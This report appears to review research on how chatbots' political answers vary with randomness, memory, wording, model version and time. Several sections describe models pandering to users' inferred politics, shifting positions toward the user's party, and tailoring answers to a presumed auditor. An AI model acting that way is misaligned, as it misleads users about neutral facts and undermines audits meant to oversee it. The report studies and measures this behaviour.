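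These calculations assume that each answer is generated independently. If a site stores its answers, someone who asks ten times in an hour may get the same response each time and learn no more than from asking once. Repeating the question within one conversation causes a similar problem, because the previous answer is part of the model's input. A careful tester would start a new conversation each time and spread the attempts over more than two hours.

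Asking the same question repeatedly could have helped show whether America.gov changed on 29 September. Suppose a researcher had asked fifty times in the morning and fifty times in the afternoon who won the 2020 election, and the share of refusals had risen from 10% to 50%. The margin of error on that 40-point rise would be about 16 points, so chance alone could not plausibly explain it. If the researcher had asked only three times in each period, the margin would be larger than the rise. Even with a clear rise, the researcher would need the operators' records to learn whether someone had edited the instructions, sent more of the questions to the other model, or updated the software.

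### Ten runs with three recent models

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports a measurement of this kind for newer models. The models predicted how 340 people who took part in a 2022 American survey had answered two questions about vaccines, rather than giving answers of their own. For each person, they received a description covering six characteristics, such as age, education and party. Huang and Lee ran every description ten times at a temperature of 0.2.

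They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a model always gives the same answer for the same person and about 0 if its answers agree no more often than they would if shuffled among all the people.

| Model | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |

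An alpha of 0.6 means that answers disagreed 40% as often as answers picked at random would, not that 40% of them changed. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's most common prediction was "strongly agree" for 68% of people and "agree" for the rest. Two answers picked at random from that mixture would differ 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 44% of the time, so an alpha of 0.6 means that the actual disagreement was about 17%. This figure is rough because it assumes that the individual runs contained the same mixture. It is close to the 18% in the earlier example, where one response had a probability of 0.9.

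These switches are surprising at such a low temperature. By the formula, an answer that scores 1 higher than the next has a probability of more than 0.99 at a temperature of 0.2. If a single draw decided each prediction, GPT-5.4-mini's scores for "agree" and "strongly agree" must have been almost equal for many people. The other two models apparently had larger gaps between their top scores.

The results may not carry over to political questions that people ask a chatbot. Guessing a stranger's survey answer is a different task from saying who won an election or which party has the better tax policy. The models also had to choose from a short list of options, which leaves much less room for variation than writing several paragraphs. And a chatbot may run at a higher temperature than 0.2.

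Variation in single answers matters less when researchers average over many of them. Huang and Lee used each model's most common answer from the ten runs. When they used one randomly chosen run instead, their main comparisons of how well the predictions matched the overall survey results still pointed in the same direction on average. The same may be true of the Washington Post's test, in which the balance of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable over five askings. If a chatbot has a 0.1 probability of answering any one of 30 questions unusually, about three answers will be unusual each time. They will often be different ones, but the total will typically vary by only one or two. A voter who asks one question twice may therefore get different answers even if the chatbot's score on a whole test is stable.

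### A new wording or a new position

Most differences between repeated answers are differences of wording. Suppose an answer is 100 pieces long, and at each step the chatbot has a 0.99 probability of choosing the most likely piece and otherwise chooses a single alternative. Two runs would match exactly only about 13% of the time. In the other 87%, the only difference might be that one says "won" and the other says "was elected". A researcher who counted every difference in text would call this chatbot very unstable, even if it never changed its position.

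Researchers have to decide what each answer says before they compare answers. One answer on America.gov named Biden as the winner, another listed the electoral votes, and a third said that fraud had not changed the outcome. The three texts have little in common, but all are consistent with Biden having won. None of the reports described here mentions an answer saying that Trump had won. GPT-5.4-mini's switches between "agree" and "strongly agree" fall between compatible and contradictory answers, since the predicted opinion changed in strength but not in direction.

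A refusal does not contradict an earlier answer, but it is a much bigger change than rephrasing because it gives the person asking no information. America.gov looks perfectly consistent on who won in 2020 only if researchers leave refusals out instead of counting them as a separate response. Refusals can also create slant even when every answer is accurate, if a chatbot refuses mainly when the facts embarrass one side. Most of the questions reporters asked America.gov were about Trump or his claims, so the refusals cannot show whether the chatbot treated the parties differently. To find out, researchers would need to ask equally awkward questions about Democrats at the same times, and repeat both sets often enough to compare refusal rates.

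## One set of election questions asked from 160 people's ChatGPT accounts

America.gov answered one editor and refused another, but one response each is not enough to tell whether this was chance or the site treated the two people differently. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran an audit of ChatGPT that could distinguish between these explanations. They collected repeated answers from the accounts of 160 American users between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterms.

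### What ChatGPT stores about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature summarizes a user's earlier conversations and gives the model that summary with each new question. Someone who once asked for help with a union newsletter and someone who asked about hunting licences may therefore get different answers to the same question about a Senate race.

Users choose very little of what goes into this memory. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user. The entries covered people's goals, intentions and beliefs as well as facts about them, and 28% contained information that EU privacy law treats as sensitive. The article also describes a study of 38 people in which chatbots with memory tended to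 mirror users' political beliefs. When the article appeared in April, nobody had directly tested how personalisation changes the way chatbots present news.

### Four answers to every question

The Princeton participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, and the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of questions through each participant's own account. The questions covered four subjects:

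- the Senate candidates' positions, for instance on corporate corruption
- the current administration, for instance the effects of its tariffs
- advice on whom to vote for, given what the person cared about most
- local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron, Michigan

The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

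The two memory-off answers came from the same account, with the same wording and settings. Any difference between them is therefore a measure of chance, mainly the random sampling of each piece of text. Suppose the judges gave one user's four answers these ratings, which are invented:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0 | −1 |
| Memory on | −2 | −3 |

Within each setting, the answers are 1 point apart. The four gaps between a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer are 2, 1, 3 and 2 points, an average of 2. The extra gap is 2 − 1 = 1 point. If memory made no difference, answers from different settings would on average be no further apart than answers from the same setting, and the extra gap would be about zero. A researcher with only one answer from each setting would have found a gap of 1 to 3 points, without knowing how much of it was chance.

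The Princeton post describes the subtraction in two ways. Its summary subtracts the gap between two memory-off answers, while its diagram subtracts the gap between two answers in the same setting, whether memory is on or off. The two methods give different results if memory makes answers more erratic without pushing them towards either party. For example, if memory-off answers always score 0 and memory-on answers score −1 or +1 at random, the first method gives an extra gap of 1 point and the second, averaged over both settings, gives half a point. With either method, an extra gap shows that memory changed the answers, but it doesn't show which party memory favoured.

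### A small shift towards the user's own party

Across all questions, the mixed pairs were 0.12 SD further apart than the memory-off pairs, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance alone would produce an extra gap this large less than once in a thousand such audits. Memory affected answers about news most.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party. If 0.12 SD is 0.1 points, this shift is about 0.08 points. If a Democrat's and a Republican's answers both moved that far, they would be about 0.17 points further apart than without memory.

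An average shift as small as 0.1 points could mean that one answer in ten moved by a whole point, or that one in thirty moved by three. The post describes one large change, for a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate.

Another example is an Ohio Republican whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs. The judges gave this person's answer −1.5 without memory and 0 when ChatGPT could use it. Memory moved this answer towards the user's party too, but it also made the answer more balanced. The post says that personalised responses "contain more partisan slant", but the 0.12 SD can't show this because it measures how far the answers are from memory-off answers. An answer can move away from those by becoming more neutral.

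The extra gap also understates how far memory moves individual answers, because chance variation partly masks small shifts. If a user's ratings vary by chance in a bell curve with an SD of half a point, two memory-off answers will differ by 0.56 points on average. If memory then moves the user's average by 0.4 points, the mixed pairs will differ by 0.65 points on average, so the extra gap is only 0.09. The Princeton result is therefore compatible with typical shifts of several tenths of a point, many towards the user's party and others away from it.

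According to the judges, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of its 576 answers about whom to vote for. Both answers came with memory on, but if memory made no difference, that would still happen by chance a quarter of the time with two recommendations. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources and attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised, though Princeton CITP reports that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

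### Two language models as judges

A constant political lean in the judges would have little effect on this comparison. If Claude rated every answer half a point too far towards the Democrats, the gaps between answers would stay the same. Random errors would also have a limited effect, because they widen the gaps within matching pairs as well as mixed ones.

Errors connected with memory would be more serious. The judges were not told which answers used memory, but an answer that mentions the user's job or children reveals that it did. The researchers removed sensitive details, though some clues may have remained. Each judge also saw all four answers to a question together, in random order. This makes small differences easier to detect, but it may lead a model to exaggerate contrasts that a person reading one answer would never notice.

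Using judges from two companies reduces the influence of either company's quirks, but one judge was an OpenAI model rating an OpenAI product, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Claude and GPT-5 mostly agreed in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but voters might apply a different standard from both. We also can't tell from a change in slant whether an answer became better or worse. If memory leads ChatGPT to mention a true and relevant fact that helps one candidate, the slant rating changes even though the answer is more complete.

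### Who took part

The audit compared each participant's memory-on answers with their own memory-off answers, so 160 people are enough to detect a small average difference. The sample is less useful for predicting what happens to other users, because people willing to install a research extension may use ChatGPT more than most and have longer histories for it to draw on. The audit also covered only one chatbot, in five states with close races, over four days.

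Two features of the design may have made the estimates too low. With memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so those answers may also be slightly personalised. Participants also read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. If they hid the most personal passages, the judges missed some of the clearest signs of personalisation.

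The researchers call the results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data. Princeton CITP republished the post on 18 November with the same main figures and warning. The shift towards the user's party is the result most likely to change, because it passed only the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that memory changes the answers at all is much stronger.

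### Simulated users who argued at length

People can also reveal their politics within a conversation. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o and Grok respond to this in *AI Pandering*. In January and February 2026, they used DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, to simulate users with five political outlooks, from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist. Each had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The simulated users never named their ideology but argued for their views on immigration, elections and vaccines. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times.

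The first measure was which news sources the chatbots recommended, and both matched the sources to the user's politics. Grok gave 95% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative characters and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones.

The second was agreement. According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. The simulated user decided when this had happened. It ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had won the chatbot over, and with another if it gave up.

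The third was confidence in facts, which the researchers measured after the conversations by asking the chatbots to rate from 0 to 100 how confident people can be in statements such as that the 2020 elections were secure. Both chatbots gave different ratings depending on the user's politics. The results for open questions were more mixed. Asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT plainly denied it in about 60 to 70% of replies to the most conservative character and in more than 85% of replies to centrists and liberals. But in practically every conversation it rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and it attributed global warming to human activity whoever was asking.

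This adaptation increased only modestly during a conversation, though the paper's summary says it "emerges rapidly". On a scale where 1 means the chatbot's text and the user's are the same, similarity was typically between about 0.65 and 0.8, and each further turn added only 0.0016. Most of the similarity was therefore there from the beginning, and some of the later increase may only reflect the user and chatbot picking up each other's vocabulary. Similarity rose fastest for the most conservative characters, who started furthest from the chatbots.

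The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because the simulated users had instructions to persuade the chatbot, so some of the agreement may be a response to their arguments instead of their politics. Some of their views, such as that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, are ones a chatbot might endorse to anyone. The differences in confidence are better evidence, because every user's conversation ended with the same questions. But 15 rounds of argument against the security of elections might lower a chatbot's confidence even if it inferred nothing about who was arguing.

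Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound because real users rarely express such consistent views. So they also examined 7,674 political conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each side's wording from −1 (liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to 1 (conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When the user's score was 1 point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. This shows that ChatGPT also adapted its wording outside simulations, but repeating a term from the question is a much weaker form of adaptation than endorsing the user's opinion.

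The conversations in *AI Pandering* produced much clearer differences than memory did in the Princeton audit. One likely reason is that a chatbot can learn far more about someone's politics from a long political argument than from a chat history mostly about recipes and emails. The Princeton questions were also requests for information, which leave less room for agreeing with the user than a debate does.

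### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

If chatbots adapt to the person asking, they may also adapt to the researchers who test them for political bias. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. The main comparison used the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. They changed only a sentence at the start, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

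| Who the asker claimed to be | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Across the six models, the conservative introduction cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. On the researchers' more precise measure of distance from each party's answers, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. This is partly because models that already agree with Democrats on most questions have little room to move further left.

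Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that another reason is that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. Before some of the questions, they had the models predict which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when given no identity for the asker, 87% when the asker was identified as a progressive, and 19% when identified as a conservative. In a separate test, 94% of replies described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's description of the asker may not reflect how it produces its answers.

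A model could also treat the introduction "as a conservative Republican" as a request for the answer a conservative would give, rather than as a cue to please the user. Multiple-choice answers don't show whose view the model is expressing, so this is hard to rule out.

Either way, a slant score from a single set of prompts describes the answers a user gets when asking in that style. This applies to the Washington Post's test, which did not use personalisation. A user could still get any one-sided answer recorded in that test, but a user who has revealed conservative views might get a different one.

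### Five facts for 100 different people

Personalisation can also change which facts people get. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 politically relevant topics. They made each request 100 times, each time describing a different invented American by details such as age, sex, education and occupation. They used software to score how similar in meaning each model's answers were, with 1 as the highest score.

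The models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, with an average of 0.86, and Grok-4 was the most consistent. Two answers can score highly because they discuss the same topic in similar language, even if they give different facts, so an average of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the facts were the same.

The scores also combine chance with the effect of the descriptions, so Banyas and colleagues ran every model 100 times with the same description. This serves the same purpose as Princeton's repeated memory-off answers. They conclude that descriptions can measurably change the content of answers as well as their style. They did not check whether the facts were true, so a model could score well by giving everyone the same false ones. Giving different people different facts can also be reasonable, since a farmer and a nurse may want to know different things about a healthcare bill.

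### Why a product can differ from its model

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send text to a model without going through the consumer product. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves out much of what shapes the answers people see. In the product, the company adds a system prompt, chooses the model version, and sets how much randomness and reasoning the model uses. It may also add search results, memory and details about the user.

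Before the midterms, the design studio Convovo tested models through their APIs on nearly 500 races, telling them to give a single name and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT made a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers, which seems to support the objection, but the Princeton questions let it decline to choose. Convovo's requirement to give a name could explain most of the difference, even if using the API had no effect.

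*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the consumer website and the API, within seconds of each other. They started a new chat each time, turned memory off and disabled tools such as web search where they could.

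The API answers were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were also more consistent, in that two attempts at the same question were 2.1 points more likely to be both right or both wrong. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API.

The researchers tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by giving the API models system prompts that had circulated publicly, and by changing the settings for randomness and reasoning. Neither method reliably made the API models behave like the website. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not reveal exactly which model version their websites use, so some comparisons may involve slightly different models.

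Their results show that researchers cannot assume ChatGPT and its API behave alike, even with personalisation off. The questions tested knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, so the results do not show which of the two is more partisan. The effects Törnberg and Schimmel found may therefore be larger or smaller in the products people use. Princeton's method avoids this problem by collecting answers from real accounts, but each answer takes much more work.

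### From a slanted answer to a changed belief

The Princeton researchers measured what ChatGPT wrote and did not test whether it changed anyone's mind. Slanted text can change minds even when it contains no false statements. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' opinions, although the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

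An average shift of 0.08 points would probably have a tiny effect. Suppose that an answer at the end of the judges' scale, 3 points from neutral, moves its reader by 8 points out of 100, and that weaker slants have proportionally smaller effects. A shift of 0.08 would then move the reader by about 0.2 points. If opinions vary as much as in the first section's worked example, researchers would need around 90,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, even after adjusting for people's first ratings. That is more people than took part in all three British experiments on 707 issues. A study of ordinary size that found no effect would therefore not show that the slant was harmless.

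Small effects could add up if someone asks political questions for years, but nobody has measured this for personalised answers. Answers slanted towards the user's own party give people less reason to change sides, so they could widen the distance between the parties without changing the average opinion.

It could also make people misjudge how much they have learned. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* mathematically models an AI adviser that is rewarded both for accuracy and for pleasing the user. People who expect the adviser to favour their side can correct for this, but they still learn less because its advice depends less on the facts. People who underestimate the favouritism mistake it for information. A Democrat and a Republican who each get an answer from ChatGPT that is slightly friendlier to their own side may both conclude that a neutral source agrees with them. Few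 users could discover this themselves, because they see only the answer from their own account.

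## How answers change with wording, model version and time

The Princeton audit lasted four days and kept the wording of each question fixed, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT would have answered differently in September or if the questions had been worded another way. To detect drift, meaning change in a model's answers over weeks or months, researchers have to keep asking the same questions and save every answer, because a company can replace a model at any time and nobody can test the old one afterwards.

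The largest record of this kind covers the 2024 US presidential campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. They collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from before July 2024, so the results are now historical, but the method is still useful.

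### Questions that should not change

The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one in its plain form and in 21 variations, which added an instruction such as "Explain your reasoning" or a statement about the user such as "I am a Democrat". They also included 32 questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

The researchers sorted the election questions by whether news could affect the answer. Campaign events should not change the answers to 158 of them, such as what Kamala Harris's voting record was before 2024, but might change the answers to the other 415, such as which candidate voters trusted most on the economy. If answers to the 158 change, the cause is probably the model or the software around it. Eight of the models also had no internet access, so they could not pick up campaign news from day to day.

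To compare answers across days, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. If **u** and **v** are the lists for two answers, the distance between them is

1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each plain question, the researchers calculated how far each day's answer was from the model's average over the whole period. The distance shows that the text changed but not how, so a reworded refusal can count as much as a new political position.

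### Three dates on which answers changed

The answers of models without internet access changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and did not change back. Only the October change has a clear explanation. The researchers had requested GPT-4o by its general name, and OpenAI switched that name from the May version to the August version. No other model's answers changed that day.

On 3 September, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed together, so an update by one company cannot explain the shift. A change in the researchers' software could have affected both companies' models. The researchers switched to a different Perplexity model that day, but it is unclear whether they changed anything else, and Gemini's answers did not shift. Recording the model version does not identify the cause either, because the researchers had requested a fixed, dated version of Claude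 3.5 Sonnet and its answers still changed on both September dates.

The changes were small, and none of the following examples reverses a political position. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender and added that Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards it declined in slightly different words and added that Harris and Trump were not the confirmed nominees. Both statements were out of date, since the Democrats had nominated Harris in August. On 24 September, when predicting Harris's ratings, the model stopped mentioning a "net unfavorable rating" and referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception".

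To save money, the researchers cut every answer off at about 100 words. In mid-October, a version of GPT-4o with web search began to hit this limit more often, which probably explains why its answers seemed to change suddenly. The limit also made Claude with web search look unusually stable, because many of its answers restated the question and were then cut off.

Between the abrupt changes, answers also fluctuated from day to day, even at temperature zero and without internet access. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers fluctuated more than Claude 3 Haiku's. Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause, but rounding differences are a plausible one, since they can alter answers even at temperature zero.

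The effect of campaign events is harder to see. After the Democrats nominated Harris, the models associated Joe Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". "Charismatic" and "compassionate" shifted mostly to Harris, and "competent" and "trustworthy" mostly to Trump. The nomination may not have caused these shifts, because most of the models had no access to news of it and the comparison period before it lasted only two weeks. The scores also exclude refusals and unsure answers, which made up more than 40% of responses for every trait.

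### Telling drift from chance

Suppose a researcher asks three chatbots the same question 50 times a day for six days, always with the same wording and in a new conversation, and counts the refusals. These counts are invented:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | SD between days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot B | 3 | 18 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 6.8 |
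| Chatbot C | 3 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 15 | 5.9 |

Each chatbot refuses 60 times out of 300, or 20%. If the probability of a refusal were 0.2 every day, the daily counts would have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8, by chance alone. Chatbot A's counts vary no more than would be expected from chance, while B's and C's vary more than twice that much.

Chatbot C's refusals rise from 10% in the first three days to 30% in the last three, which looks like a lasting change. Chatbot B's refusals go up and down, perhaps because its operator sends requests to different models on different days. But if C were as erratic as B, its three lowest days would come first by luck one time in 20. The researcher should therefore continue for another week or two before concluding that C has drifted. Someone who asked each chatbot once a day would typically get one refusal in total from each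 and could not tell them apart.

Cen and colleagues asked each form of a question only once a day, so they could not compare changes between days with how much answers varied within a day. Repeating the questions would have been expensive, as the project already cost about $33,500 on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google. They could still detect abrupt changes because the answers to many questions shifted on the same day and did not shift back.

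### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study closer to the invented example, with two runs per model every day. It found at least three changes that lasted for days and coincided with something identifiable:

- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended. On several days it gave August 2026, and its judgments changed on exactly those days.
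- Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its judgments were different for the rest of the month.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral responses on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

The Claude Sonnet 5 result suggests that people using one product name may have been getting different models, or different instructions, on different days.

Refusal rates can change too. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe AI Watchman, their system for asking models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. Its results suggest that GPT-4.1 may have refused substantially more questions about Israel in August 2025. The next month, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, then returned to its earlier rate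 a week later. Metaxa and Engler accept that the timing does not prove a connection. Tracking so many topics also produces false alarms by chance, about ten a week for 200 topics with no real change at the usual 5% threshold.

How researchers count refusals can also hide a change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July responded to users with different political identities about abortion. The two versions differed in which users they answered and what positions they took, but the difference disappeared from the average when refusals counted as neutral answers. For example, a chatbot that refuses to answer 100 people has the same average as one that tells 50 people it strongly supports abortion rights and tells the other 50 it strongly opposes them. Nobody can check the comparison with more questions because Grok 3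 is no longer available.

The LLM Election Observatory tracked chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms, including whether fraud was likely to affect the result and which party would win the Senate. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) borrows five of its questions, along with articles that chatbots had cited in answers the Observatory collected on 1 and 20 September. One of the articles wrongly attributed views about 9/11 to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. When a chatbot searches the web, its answer can change because the articles it finds have changed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* avoids this by giving the AI systems a fixed set of ten search results for each question. Princeton CITP objects that audits such as the Observatory's usually use an API instead of the consumer product.

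### Stated traits and indirect questions

In the MIT data, answers also changed when the model was given a sentence about the user. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the healthcare debate to a self-declared Democrat, it began with Democrats' support for wider access and affordability. For a Republican, it listed Republican priorities such as less government involvement and lower costs. The facts were similar, but the order and emphasis differed. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive to such statements and GPT-4 generally the least, while GPT-4o reacted most to the user's party. Some of this was ordinary fluctuation, since answers to simple questions about election procedure varied as well. The MIT researchers collected only one answer a day, so they could not subtract this fluctuation as the Princeton team did.

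Asking a model indirectly who would win could change the winner its answers implied. Many models refused to predict the result, so the researchers asked them how all voters, and each candidate's voters, would answer exit-poll questions. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 36% of all voters hold some opinion. If everyone votes for one of the two and *h* is Harris's share of the vote, then 60*h* + 20(1 − *h*) = 36, so *h* is 0.4 and the model's answers imply a Trump win.

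GPT-4o's answers do not seem to have been based on one consistent election forecast. Its answers about taxes and inflation implied more Trump voters, while its answers about education, immigration and racial equality implied more Harris voters. On one question, its figure for all voters was lower than its figure for any candidate's voters, which is impossible however the vote is split.

### Nine models on 24 disputed issues

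Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested whether rewording could change a model's position. They asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 mostly international issues. They worded a direct question on each issue three ways and took the majority answer as the model's position. They then tried four other methods, each also with three wordings.

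| Change to the question | Positions that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A brief argument for the other side | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Brief arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| The question turned round | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| A local language (seven models, 18 issues) | 30 of 126 | 24% |

Of the 216 positions, 118 stayed the same under every method. No method changed any model's position that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. Only Mistral-7B, a small model, changed from the position that Ukraine was the justified side in the war with Russia. Positions were least stable on whether religion should play a role in politics, where every model changed at least once. Eight of the nine models changed position on Kashmir, and eight on whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring. Grok-3-mini changed position on five issues, GPT-5 on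 nine and Mistral-7B on 19.

DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on Tibet and the South China Sea under all four methods, but two of the methods changed its position on Xinjiang. Language mattered most in disputes between countries with different languages, where 36.7% of positions reversed when the question switched from one language to the other. For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

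Some changes in the table are not contradictions. Alali and colleagues reversed the question "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" by asking the same about Israelis, but a model can consistently answer yes to both. This may help explain why eight of the nine models appeared to change position on that issue.

Chance could also account for many of the changes, because the researchers used a high temperature of 0.9 and asked each wording once. Suppose a model takes one side 80% of the time, whatever the wording. The majority of three answers will be for the other side about 10% of the time, so two sets of three will disagree about 19% of the time. That is more than the 13% that changed when the question was reversed. A model that takes one side 95% of the time would appear to change in only about 1% of comparisons. The results are therefore most reliable for the issues on which nearly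 every model kept the same position.

### Replying to politicians' posts

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,600 real social media posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the politician's position. It also replied to the post and wrote a comment to accompany it. Another model then classified the reply and the comment.

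Some positions were fairly consistent. GPT-5.6 Luna reliably supported 42% of posts by Russia's opposition and opposed 2%, but supported only 4% of posts by the ruling party and opposed 17%. Most models also favoured posts by American Democrats over those by Republicans.

Consistency was much lower for one small model, Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 posts. At least four of its five multiple-choice answers agreed for 1,460 posts. Its multiple-choice answers, reply and comment all took the same position for only 714 of those posts (48.9%).

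To find out why, two people read the responses to 30 posts on which the three methods disagreed, making 90 assessments in all:

- In 22, the response agreed or disagreed only weakly, for instance with heavy qualifications.
- In 10, it addressed a secondary point instead of the post's main claim.
- In 9, it cited a lack of information.
- In 5, all of them multiple-choice answers, the model refused to take a position.
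- In 3, the classifying model had chosen the wrong label.

Refusals and answers to a different point made up about a sixth of the assessments, and hesitant answers were more common than either. These shares are rough because the sample is small and the researchers chose it to cover the six most common patterns of disagreement. The classifier may also be less accurate than its three errors suggest, since it misjudged 4 of 35 replies and 7 of 35 comments in an earlier check.

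Post-training can make a model look less consistent by training it to give neutral answers more often. For Gemma, the share of neutral multiple-choice answers rose from 3.1% before instruction training to 22.1% after it, and agreement between answers fell from 60.8% to 49.5%. When the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers, agreement was about 68% both before and after training. The extra disagreement came mostly from switches between taking a side and staying neutral.

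### Signal and noise in a political questionnaire

Many studies summarise a model's politics with the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate how far they agree with 62 statements. The test gives two scores from −10 to 10, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They used 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details for each set-up.

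The signal in this study is how far apart a model's scores are when it plays different political roles, such as a libertarian left-winger or an authoritarian right-winger. The noise is the variation that remains within a role. It has two parts, which add up as follows:

total variance = average variance under a single prompt + variance between the averages of different prompts

Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, although the roles usually stayed in the same regions of the compass. The order of the options can matter even more. With the standard order, a model that always chose the first option would score 4.36 points towards authoritarian, whatever the statements said.

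Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and their labels and averaged the results, which cancels out such habits. Most models then leaned towards the libertarian left. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed that way. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, but its answers pointed each way equally often, as random answers would. A score near the centre can therefore mean that a model is barely responding to the statements, rather than that it is moderate.

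A low temperature can hide noise. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of agreeing with a statement in one wording and a 45% chance in another. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, so it always agrees with the first wording and never with the second. With agreement scored as 1 and disagreement as 0, the variances in this invented example are:

| Temperature | Under a single wording | Between wordings | Total |
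|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
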